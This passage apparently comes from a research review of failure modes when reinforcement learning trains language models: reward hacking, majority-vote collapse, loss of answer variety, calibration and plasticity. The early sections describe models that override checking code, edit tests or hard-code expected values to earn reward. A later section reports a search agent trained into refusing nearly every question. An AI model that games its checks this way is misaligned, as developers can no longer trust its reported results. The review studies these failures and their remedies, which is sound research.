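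The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Afterwards, it cheated in 41%. It typically hard-coded the expected values, whereas in the puzzles the fine-tuned models had learned to override the checking code. Khalifa and colleagues left out solutions that failed the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass them wouldn't look honest. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how well the model can program.

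### Did the models unlearn arithmetic?

As the models cheated more, true reward levelled off in the two that had learned to cheat unaided. It fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had seen the contaminated examples. Khalifa and colleagues describe this as unlearning, in which cheating displaces genuine reasoning.

However, they measured true reward while the models could still edit the checking code. A model that overrides the check and leaves the answer blank scores 0, however good it is at arithmetic. An attempt counts as cheating only if its true reward is 0, so a cheating rate of 96% limits the average true reward to 4%. A model that could solve a third of the puzzles it tried, but tried only 4% of them, would have an average true reward of about 1%.

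When the true reward levels off, there may be even less damage. A model that solves the 40% of puzzles it can and cheats on the rest has a true reward of 40% and a cheating rate of 60%, without losing any correct solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models that levelled off, had a cheating rate of about 60%. It usually cheated by changing the target to match an answer it had already worked out, which still involved some arithmetic. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always overrode the checking code, which requires no arithmetic.

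Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes which approach a model takes, and has less effect on how well each approach works. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed relatively stable during training, while their frequencies shifted. If the same holds for exploits, a model's true reward could collapse with little loss of skill. But the paper studied ways of reasoning about a problem, and a model that always overrides the tests may not practise any of them.

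In another run of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and kept the reinforcement learning the same. The loophole was still there, but cheating stayed near zero, so this run is close to one with an accurate reward. True reward reached about 78%.

The contaminated model's true reward ended more than 70 points lower. That gap could include puzzles it could solve but no longer tried to, skill it never acquired because cheating took over first, and skill it had and then lost. The scores alone can't separate these.

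Other runs deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points of reward for cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, and true reward recovered and kept improving. Even the smallest penalty can have a large effect because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts cheat and score 0.75 while one solves the puzzle and scores 1, the scores differ again, and the solution gets an advantage of +2.65. A larger penalty would produce the same advantage in this group.

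The penalties applied from the start of reinforcement learning, before cheating had become a habit, so the recovery does not prove that a model can recover from habitual cheating.

A further experiment comes closer to testing whether the real skill survives. Khalifa and colleagues added a note about the loophole to the training prompts, and the model cheated in nearly every attempt. When they removed the note at test time, the cheating almost disappeared, so it was largely a response to the note. True reward dropped early in training and later partly recovered, which suggests that at least some of the skill survived. The disappearance of cheating alone would not show this, since a model can also fail the puzzles without cheating.

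The result that looks most like real capability loss came from forbidding cheating in the prompt. True reward settled at around 40% with a mild instruction not to modify the tests, but fell to zero with a stricter one. The model rarely cheated under the stricter instruction, so cheating can't explain the zero. Once every attempt fails, GRPO has no successes to reinforce, and the model may stay stuck. The model might have lost its ability to do arithmetic, or it might only have stopped returning answers in a usable form.

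A more direct test would be to take the model that cheats 96% of the time, prevent it from changing the checking code or the puzzle, tell it about the restriction, and ask for solutions. If it solved about 78% of the puzzles, like the model trained on clean examples, then learning to cheat would not have reduced its skill. If it only matched its score from before reinforcement learning, it would have failed to improve but lost no existing skill. Only a score below that would suggest capability loss, and even then the skill might return quickly with practice. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the checking code read-only as a safeguard, but they did not report testing their cheating models this way.

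### Coding ability with the tests repaired

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to measuring the underlying skill. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps on programming tasks with loopholes, again with eight attempts per task. The tasks included bugs in real Python projects and competition problems, some of which let the model edit the tests. They also trained two versions of the model that had first learned a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation.

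Programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions can measure cheating, because no correct program can pass them. On such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style problems, gpt-oss-20b passed 3% of the impossible tests before training and 38% afterwards. The versions trained on rules also learned to cheat.

Khursheed and colleagues then gave the models the original tasks, whose tests don't contradict the instructions. After training on the hackable tasks, the models performed better on LiveCodeBench and worse on SWE-bench, which consists of bugs from real software projects.

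Some of the improvement on LiveCodeBench may come from cheating, because repairing the tests lets a correct program pass but doesn't stop a model from passing by hard-coding the expected values. Successful cheating can only have raised the SWE-bench score, so the drop there is better evidence that something got worse. But the drop doesn't show lost skill, because a model might try a shortcut that fails on a bug it could have fixed with more careful work.

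In some runs, Khursheed and colleagues kept the same hackable programming tasks but added questions on which the model earned reward for following its rules. One model's score on the original LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 66% to 82%, and the other's score on SWE-bench rose from 49% to 57%. Both models still cheated on the impossible tasks at least as much as they did after training on the hackable tasks alone. So a model can become a better programmer while it learns to cheat, and learning the exploits doesn't inevitably lower its SWE-bench score. Adding ordinary chat requests instead brought no such gains, so the questions about rules may have contributed to the improvement.

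Khursheed and colleagues also ran a control, training the two rule-following models on bug-fixing tasks whose tests were restored before grading, so editing the tests didn't help. These models' cheating rates on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks were then 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training on the hackable tasks. They used this control to compare cheating and other behaviour, but did not report how it affected scores on the original programming tasks, so we can't tell whether the loopholes caused the drop on SWE-bench or whether 50 steps of other programming practice would have done the same.

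The cheating rates also suggest that these models were still far from routinely cheating on all eight attempts in a group. If a model cheats on each attempt independently 52% of the time, it cheats on all eight in only about 1 group in 190. Most groups would still contain honest attempts, and training could reward the ones that succeeded. The results are therefore better evidence of how an exploit first spreads than of what happens to a skill after a long period without practice.

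Outside programming, the effects were small. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, dipped slightly after training on the hackable tasks.

These results exclude one badly damaged run of the nine on the hackable tasks alone. In that run, the model's reasoning was missing on most turns, and only 11% of its answers on a separate test of cheating were usable. Excluding it could make the average capability loss look smaller than it was, and it may be the most important run in the study for measuring that loss. The exclusion does make sense for measuring how often models cheat, because unusable answers are little evidence of cheating either way.

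## Collapse when a model's own agreement or confidence is the reward

The arithmetic puzzles and coding tasks came with tests, which models tampered with. Many other problems have no tests or answer key. Writing reliable answers takes experts' time, and the problems worth training on get harder as models improve. Once a model matches the experts, there may be nobody who can write the key. Researchers have therefore tried self-generated rewards, which a program computes from the model's own outputs.

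The most common reward of this kind is a majority vote. The software samples several answers to a problem, treats the most frequent final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it. If five of eight attempts give 12, those five earn 1 and the other three earn 0, whether or not 12 is correct. The answer a model reaches most often is more likely to be right than its other answers, so the vote is a reasonable proxy at the start of training. Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so most of the experiments use mathematics.

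A confidence reward instead uses the model's own token probabilities. One version multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for each next token are from giving every token the same probability. Both rewards increase as the model becomes more confident in what it writes.

### What a vote does to a single problem

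He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of majority voting on one problem. In their idealised training step, the model moves to the policy with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it was just before the step. At that policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the following quantity must be the same for every answer:

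reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability).

Answers that match the majority have a reward of 1 and the others have 0, so the logarithm must be 1/β higher for the matching ones. In other words, the step multiplies the probability of every matching answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer's share was p, its new share is

p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

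The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose β is 1, and the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30%, and other wrong answers the remaining 30%.

| Steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Right at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 79% |
| 2 | 83% | 8.4% | 51% |
| 3 | 93% | 3.5% | 25% |

At the start of training, the model finds the right answer at least once in nearly every set of eight attempts. Three steps later, it does so in only a quarter of the sets. After ten steps, the right answer would come up about once in 29,000 attempts, so there would be almost no correct answers to reinforce, even with a perfect answer key.

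He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes and every step makes some minimum amount of progress. If each step reaches the ideal policy, the combined share of the other answers is eventually multiplied by about e^(−1/β) per step, so when β is 1 it falls to about 37% of its previous size. To check the assumptions, they trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

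The penalty in this derivation can't prevent convergence, because it measures the distance from the latest model, which changes throughout training. A penalty tied to the original model would hold the wrong answer at 64% in the example. He et al. tried such a penalty with β = 0.005, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. But in the idealised arithmetic, a β that small still lets training multiply the majority answer's probability by e^200, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

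The same process, which He and colleagues call sharpening, helps when the majority answer is right. Suppose the majority answer is right on six problems in ten, again with a 40% share, and the other four problems look like the one in the table. Sharpening would raise the model's average accuracy from 36% to 60%. But the share of problems it could solve within eight attempts would fall from 97% to 60%, so it would lose the ability to solve some problems while its average score improved. In this example, sharpening would never take average accuracy below its starting level.

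### What happens in training

Accuracy can fall almost to nothing. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, twice on about 17,000 mathematics problems, first rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers, then rewarding answers that matched the true ones. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained with majority voting at first did as well as the other or better, but its accuracy then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

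He and colleagues tuned the main training settings to see whether better engineering could prevent collapse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 with 16, but with 8 it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. More attempts make the vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards whatever answer wins. When they combined all the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

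*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised in mathematics. Majority voting roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, whereas a run trained with the true answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by the same answer to almost every problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

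A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answering "0" to every mathematics problem. The paper proposes a reward that also depends on whether the intermediate steps of an answer consistently point to its conclusion. A small Llama model trained with this reward scored 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, against 51.8% when trained with true answers, although the model still supplies the reward itself.

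The form of the collapse depends on the reward. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on the same model and found three patterns:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.
- **Ever shorter answers.** Multiplying token probabilities favours brevity. If every token has a probability of 0.99, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.90 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.37.
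- **Repetition.** Two other rewards average the model's certainty over all the tokens in an answer. Text that repeats itself is very easy to predict, so padding an answer with repetition raises the average.

A wider comparison suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With majority voting as the reward, only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved and stayed stable. A general Qwen model improved at science, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, in one case after only about 200 steps, although it had been among the most stable rewards in He and colleagues' runs.

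Rahman et al. also made a small Llama model much less fragile by training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions, before reinforcement learning. Majority voting then improved its scores. In experiments by He et al., a base Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning never collapsed during the run. He et al. use the time to collapse, which they call the Model Collapse Step, to predict how much a model will gain from training on true answers.

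Greater size was no protection. In He and colleagues' comparisons within model families, the larger model collapsed sooner.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain the collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer, chosen before training and kept fixed. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept most of their gains even with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, deteriorated once half the labels were wrong. A fixed answer key can be mostly wrong without making the model give the same answer to every question. But a majority vote changes with the model, so any drift in the model's answers also changes which answers training rewards.

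### Why the collapse spreads across problems

Sharpening explains why a model becomes sure of a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it starts giving that answer to problems it used to solve. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes an explanation based on all the problems sharing the same network.

Ding's simplified model has N problems, each with two possible answers, say "yes" and "no". The leaning towards one answer on each problem has a part specific to that problem and a part common to all of them, such as a general bias towards "yes". The reward on each problem trains both that problem's specific part and the common part, so with 1,000 problems the common part receives 1,000 times as much training as any specific part.

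If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their pushes on the common part cancel out. The outcome then depends on how they respond to a small accidental bias. With three attempts per problem, the average push towards "yes" is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the current chance of "yes". The table applies the same small bias to undecided problems and to confident ones, and shows how the chance of "yes" changes, the two pushes and their sum.

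| Problems | Leaning "yes" | Leaning "no" | Pushes before | Pushes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 60% → 65% | 40% → 45% | 0.048 − 0.048 = 0 | 0.068 − 0.024 = +0.044 |
| Confident | 90% → 92% | 10% → 12% | 0.072 − 0.072 = 0 | 0.063 − 0.080 = −0.017 |

When the model is undecided, with a chance of answering "yes" between 21% and 79%, a slight bias towards "yes" pushes it further towards "yes", so the bias grows. When the model is more confident than that, the push goes the other way and the bias shrinks.

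The outcome therefore depends on whether the model becomes confident in its answer to each problem before the common bias takes over. Sharpening gradually builds this confidence, which protects each answer from the bias, but it takes longer when there are more problems because each gets a smaller share of the training. The bias grows at the same speed regardless of the number of problems. Above some critical number, the bias takes over first, and the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

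In one set of Ding's simulations, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its starting level below that number but fell to chance above it, even though the initial majority was right on 80% of the problems. Halving the strength of the common part raises the critical number more than fourfold.

He and colleagues had already seen a similar threshold in a language model. Over 600 steps, training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. (512 is close to Ding's 536 only by coincidence, since Ding chose the strength of the common part.) Each step used 32 problems, for a total of 19,200 visits. The model therefore practised each problem 600 times in a set of 32, which gave it ample opportunity to settle on an answer, but saw each problem only about once in the largest set, of 16,384.

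Ding tested the explanation in a small network that reads six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. One version never collapsed. In that version, swapping the two halves of the input always reverses the network's answer, which rules out a common bias. When Ding added a common bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network with two answers.

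The theory is worse at predicting which networks will collapse. Predictions from measurements taken before the network was trained on the reward were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced overall. The bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

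It is also unclear how the theory fits with the effect of taking more attempts per problem. In Ding's model, more attempts raise the critical number of problems needed to cause a collapse, which should make collapse less likely. He et al. found that more attempts made collapse come sooner. The results don't strictly conflict, because Ding measures collapse in problems and He et al. measure it in steps, but neither result alone is a good reason to change the number of attempts.

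### How wrong votes can help

Shared parameters can also make majority voting work better than the arithmetic for a single problem allows. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on 30 competition problems, without giving it the answers. Its average accuracy on those problems reached 68.1%, while a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the original model scored 50.8%. Training therefore did more than make the model repeat its original majority answers.

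Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this happens because wrong votes tend to cancel each other out. If 100 correctly labelled problems each push the model's parameters one unit in the same direction, for instance towards more careful algebra, their combined push is 100 units. If 100 wrongly labelled problems each push one unit in unrelated directions, their combined push is typically only about 10 units. The update then still points mostly towards better mathematics, even though half the labels are wrong.

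Wilson and colleagues checked this by computing the updates that majority voting and true answers would produce from the same attempts. In five Qwen and Llama models, the two updates pointed in the same direction once the researchers corrected for sampling noise. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority-vote update improved the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

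The pattern of the errors mattered far more than their number, because errors with a common cause add up just as the useful contributions to the update do. Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of each update with that of the update from the true labels, using the cosine, which is 1 when the directions are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping about 30% by that rule made it slightly negative.

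This result is compatible with Ding's account, because a growing bias towards one answer is an error with a common cause. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways, but analysed only the first 20 steps, long before the collapses He and colleagues saw with their usual settings. Over the nine steps they examined most closely, the errors from successive updates already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Majority voting looks safe in the short runs where its errors are mostly unrelated, but these experiments don't show how long that lasts.

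At step 20, rewarding true answers still worked better than rewarding majority answers. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the majority reward raised the accuracy of single attempts by 24 points and the true-answer reward raised it by 26. The gap was much wider when accuracy was measured by a vote over 64 attempts, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority reward and to 84.5% with the true-answer reward. Most of the benefit of the majority reward therefore came from making the model give its best existing answer more reliably rather than from finding better answers.

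Training on a small set of problems can give the benefit with less risk of collapse. He and colleagues trained a model only on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems, yet it improved on two other sets of competition problems and didn't collapse. The improvement can't have come from learning correct answers, but some of it may have come from learning to present answers properly, which other researchers have suggested explains early gains from self-generated rewards.

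### Checks that don't depend on the vote

Another remedy is to take the reward from somewhere other than the model's own vote. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two or more models answer the same problems, and each earns a reward for matching the majority answer of another. Training with ordinary majority voting collapsed in the same comparison, while Co-RL stayed stable and raised the models' average scores by 3.0 to 7.9 points across seven benchmarks. It works best with models from different families, because their mistakes overlap less. The reward is still flawed, because two models that both answered "0" to everything would earn full marks.

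A check that tests the answer itself, like the one for the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, closes that gap. Compilers and programs that verify mathematical proofs work similarly, and they don't become less accurate as the model's answers drift. These checks can still have loopholes, as the earlier experiments with editable tests showed.

He and colleagues tried an intermediate version on arithmetic puzzles, where the model being trained also judged whether each proposed expression was correct. This worked much better than a confidence reward. The model's judgments became less accurate after about 200 steps, apparently because it had begun to exploit its own judging, but their accuracy then recovered while the true reward kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one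 of the two judging prompts, so this method depends on how well the model can judge.

### Reward hacking and lost competence together

Shafayat and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all call the collapse reward hacking. The term fits, because the model earns the maximum reward without solving the problems. The collapse is also the clearest case so far of training on a proxy making a model less capable.

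The majority-vote experiments include a control that most studies of capability loss lack, in which the same model is trained on the same problems with true answers. With true answers, the model kept improving or held its gains when the majority-vote run fell, so long training by itself can't explain the loss. In one of He and colleagues' tests, which kept the initial votes fixed and made 1,024 updates, the model's scores on all three sets of competition problems dropped to zero.

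The benchmarks also score each answer against a true key, so a model gains nothing by agreeing with its other attempts. If it still answers "0" on a benchmark, it is giving a failing answer that earns no reward there.

Wrong answers are enough to start the decline, because training reinforces whichever answer is most common. The model doesn't have to discover a trick, such as editing a file, so a developer who searched the early attempts for cheating would find only ordinary mistakes.

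A model that gives a stock answer may still have the skill to solve the problem. After 846 steps of majority voting on science problems, one of Rahman and colleagues' models was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a physics problem, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Shafayat and colleagues' model, by contrast, wrote near-random text before its stock answer, so its working would have earned no credit from a grader.

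## Loss of variety and of the ability to keep learning

A majority-vote reward can leave a model giving the same answer to every question. Training on a correct answer key also reduces the variety of answers, but less severely, and an average score can hide the loss because most of the remaining answers are right. Long training can also make a network slower to learn anything new. Researchers call this plasticity loss, and it stays hidden until someone trains the network on something new.

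### How correct rewards reduce variety

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ p × ln p.

If the coding model chooses equally among four ways of fixing a bug, the entropy is 1.39. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy is 0.17. For language models, researchers usually average the entropy over the tokens of an answer. The earlier words largely determine most tokens, so the average is often low even before training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose average entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

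Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive how an average training step changes the score behind each option's probability. The change is proportional to

the option's probability × (its advantage − the average advantage).

Suppose the coding model has two proper ways to fix a bug, A and B, which it uses 30% and 10% of the time. Its other attempts fail. A and B earn the same reward, but training reinforces A three times as strongly because the model tries it three times as often. The table applies this rule until the model nearly always passes.

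| Chance of passing | Fix A | Fix B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 57% | 12.5% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 0.22 |

B gains a little probability at first, while both fixes take probability from the failures, and then loses probability to A. In the idealised account given earlier, reinforcement learning removes wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the right ones. Here the ratio of A to B rises from 3:1 to about 24:1, even though the reward is accurate.

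Small samples make this worse. If the only proper fix comes up in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts won't contain it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that on such problems, a model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it samples a right one.

### Is lost entropy the price of accuracy?

Cui and colleagues proposed a formula linking accuracy R to entropy H, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports:

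R = b − a × e^H.

With b at 0.6 and a at 0.1, accuracy is 0.33 when entropy is 1, 0.48 when it is 0.2 and 0.50 when it is zero. On this account, a model gains accuracy by losing entropy, so it stops improving once its entropy reaches zero.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found a way to raise accuracy without giving up entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. The formula therefore seems to describe runs in which nobody controls the entropy.

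Clipping is part of the cause, because under the usual 20% limit a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one batch. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy rose instead of collapsing.

Low entropy is a poor measure of damage, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested several training methods, one of which drove entropy close to zero early on. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with that method still solved 71% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

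### Can the trained model solve fewer problems?

To find out whether narrowing costs a model any solutions, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Average pass@1 has risen to 45%, but average pass@256 has dropped to 61%.

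Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models beat their starting models when both had one attempt at a problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

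A starting model might overtake the trained one by luck, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. The researchers therefore checked the reasoning on problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Making the trained model's sampling more random, until its entropy matched the starting model's, improved its pass@k slightly. Its pass@k was still lower than the starting model's, so the lost entropy explains only part of the gap. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

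*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) proposes another cause, interference between problems. Most successes come from problems the model already solves, so training reinforces the methods that suit those problems, which can lower the success rate on others.

### Evidence that training adds solutions

Yao and colleagues argue that shrinkage is only the first of two stages. Early on, the model samples familiar answers and hardly ever the best one, so the familiar answers become more probable. This increase slows as their probability approaches 100%. If the model then happens to sample a better answer, that answer gets a positive advantage and starts to replace the familiar one.

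This second stage requires the rare answer to receive a higher reward than the familiar one. In the table, fix B never recovers because fix A is just as good. A better method can recover on problems where the familiar one works only some of the time, if the run lasts long enough and the better method hasn't become too rare to sample.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes would happen without training, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256. A second, more convincing experiment restricted the updates to problems with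 no successes in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how new solutions can arise from old skills. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time.

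They tested this with four invented systems of algebra, which could not have been in the models' earlier training data. Training covered only single operations, and the tests chained two to five of them. The models began to solve chains they could not solve before, and their success rate on a chain correlated with the product of their success rates on its steps (correlations of 0.69 to 0.96).

The same runs made some problems harder for the models, including some single operations. Training maximises the average reward, so an update that helps many problems and harms a few can still raise it. The researchers call this capability erosion, and it happened even though the answers were checked against an exact key.

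Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues look for reasoning that the starting model would almost never produce, and find little. Wang and colleagues count a problem as newly solved when the model's success rate on it crosses a threshold, even if the model could already do every step.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for changes in the network itself. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from one training run on school arithmetic. They planted errors in worked solutions and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect them from the network's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of error in every version, with no trend. The activity did change at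 the final answer, where a probe could distinguish early versions from late ones with a score of 0.93, but on the reasoning steps it did little better than chance.

This suggests that the training mostly changed what the model gave as its answer. But the earliest version had already been trained for 200 steps, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. First-try accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points over the whole run, so there was little internal change to find.

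Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in this run, a difference of three problems out of the 128 tested. That is no evidence that the range of problems the model can solve shrank, and very little evidence that it grew.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 features, or patterns of activity inside the network, that contributed nothing measurable to reasoning early in training but clearly contributed by the end. The two results are compatible because a network can form new features for reasoning while its detection of arithmetic slips stays the same.

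### What pass@k says about competence

Success on pass@k is good evidence that a model can still solve a problem, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. After 256 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and a different prompt might raise it.

A high score can also mislead, because answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would give a pass@256 of 23%. Luck matters far less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

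Suppose training lowers the coding model's success rate on a difficult bug from 2% to 0.2%. Its pass@256 then drops from 99% to 40%. This isn't capability loss in the sense used here, because the model couldn't reliably fix the bug before training either. The drop still matters if a developer has a good automatic check and can run hundreds of attempts. It also matters for further training, because a method that the model never samples can't earn a reward.

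### Confidence and admitting ignorance

A reward for correct answers measures correctness accurately, but it is only a proxy for reliability, which also includes knowing when to say "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) measured the effect with unanswerable questions. After reinforcement learning, every model tested refused them significantly less often. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports conflicting findings on the wider pattern. One study found that reinforcement learning reduces invented facts when it follows a full round of fine-tuning on examples, while another found that it often increases them even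 then.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and found that confidence rose throughout training. Accuracy improved, but a measure of calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

Jin and colleagues examined the probabilities their model assigned to its own answers. Before training, right answers were clearly more probable than wrong ones. After training, both were more probable and the gap between them was smaller. Pushing entropy down made this effect worse, and the entropy bonus reduced it.

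Answering too readily is a propensity, which a different instruction might change. The narrower gap is closer to a lost capability, because the model's probabilities are now less useful for picking out its mistakes. Bangera and Gupta studied a different model, but their probes suggest that a network may still register an error internally when its output doesn't reveal it.

Adding what the reward left out helps. The method in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) prevented the decline in calibration and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

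A badly chosen reward for refusing can be worse than none. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained a search agent from scratch with GRPO and gave it a reward of just 0.05 for refusing. The agent ended up refusing 99.9% of the time.

GRPO's scaling lets a tiny reward for refusing have a large effect, as it did with the small penalties for cheating on the arithmetic puzzles. If one attempt is a refusal and the other seven are wrong, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. If one of those seven had been correct, the refusal's advantage would have been −0.25. An untrained agent rarely answers correctly, so refusing spreads before the agent learns to search.

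### When a network stops learning

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity loss as how much worse a previously trained network does than a new one after both get the same amount of training on the same new task. This differs from forgetting, because a network can keep all its old skills and still be slow to learn new ones.

Two measurements often accompany loss of the ability to keep learning: the number of inactive units and the feature rank. An inactive (or dormant) unit outputs almost nothing whatever the input, so it contributes nothing to the network's decisions. Feature rank counts the independent ways the activity in a network's last hidden layer varies across inputs. If all 500 units in a layer rise and fall together, the rank is 1, and the network can only place each input along a single line.

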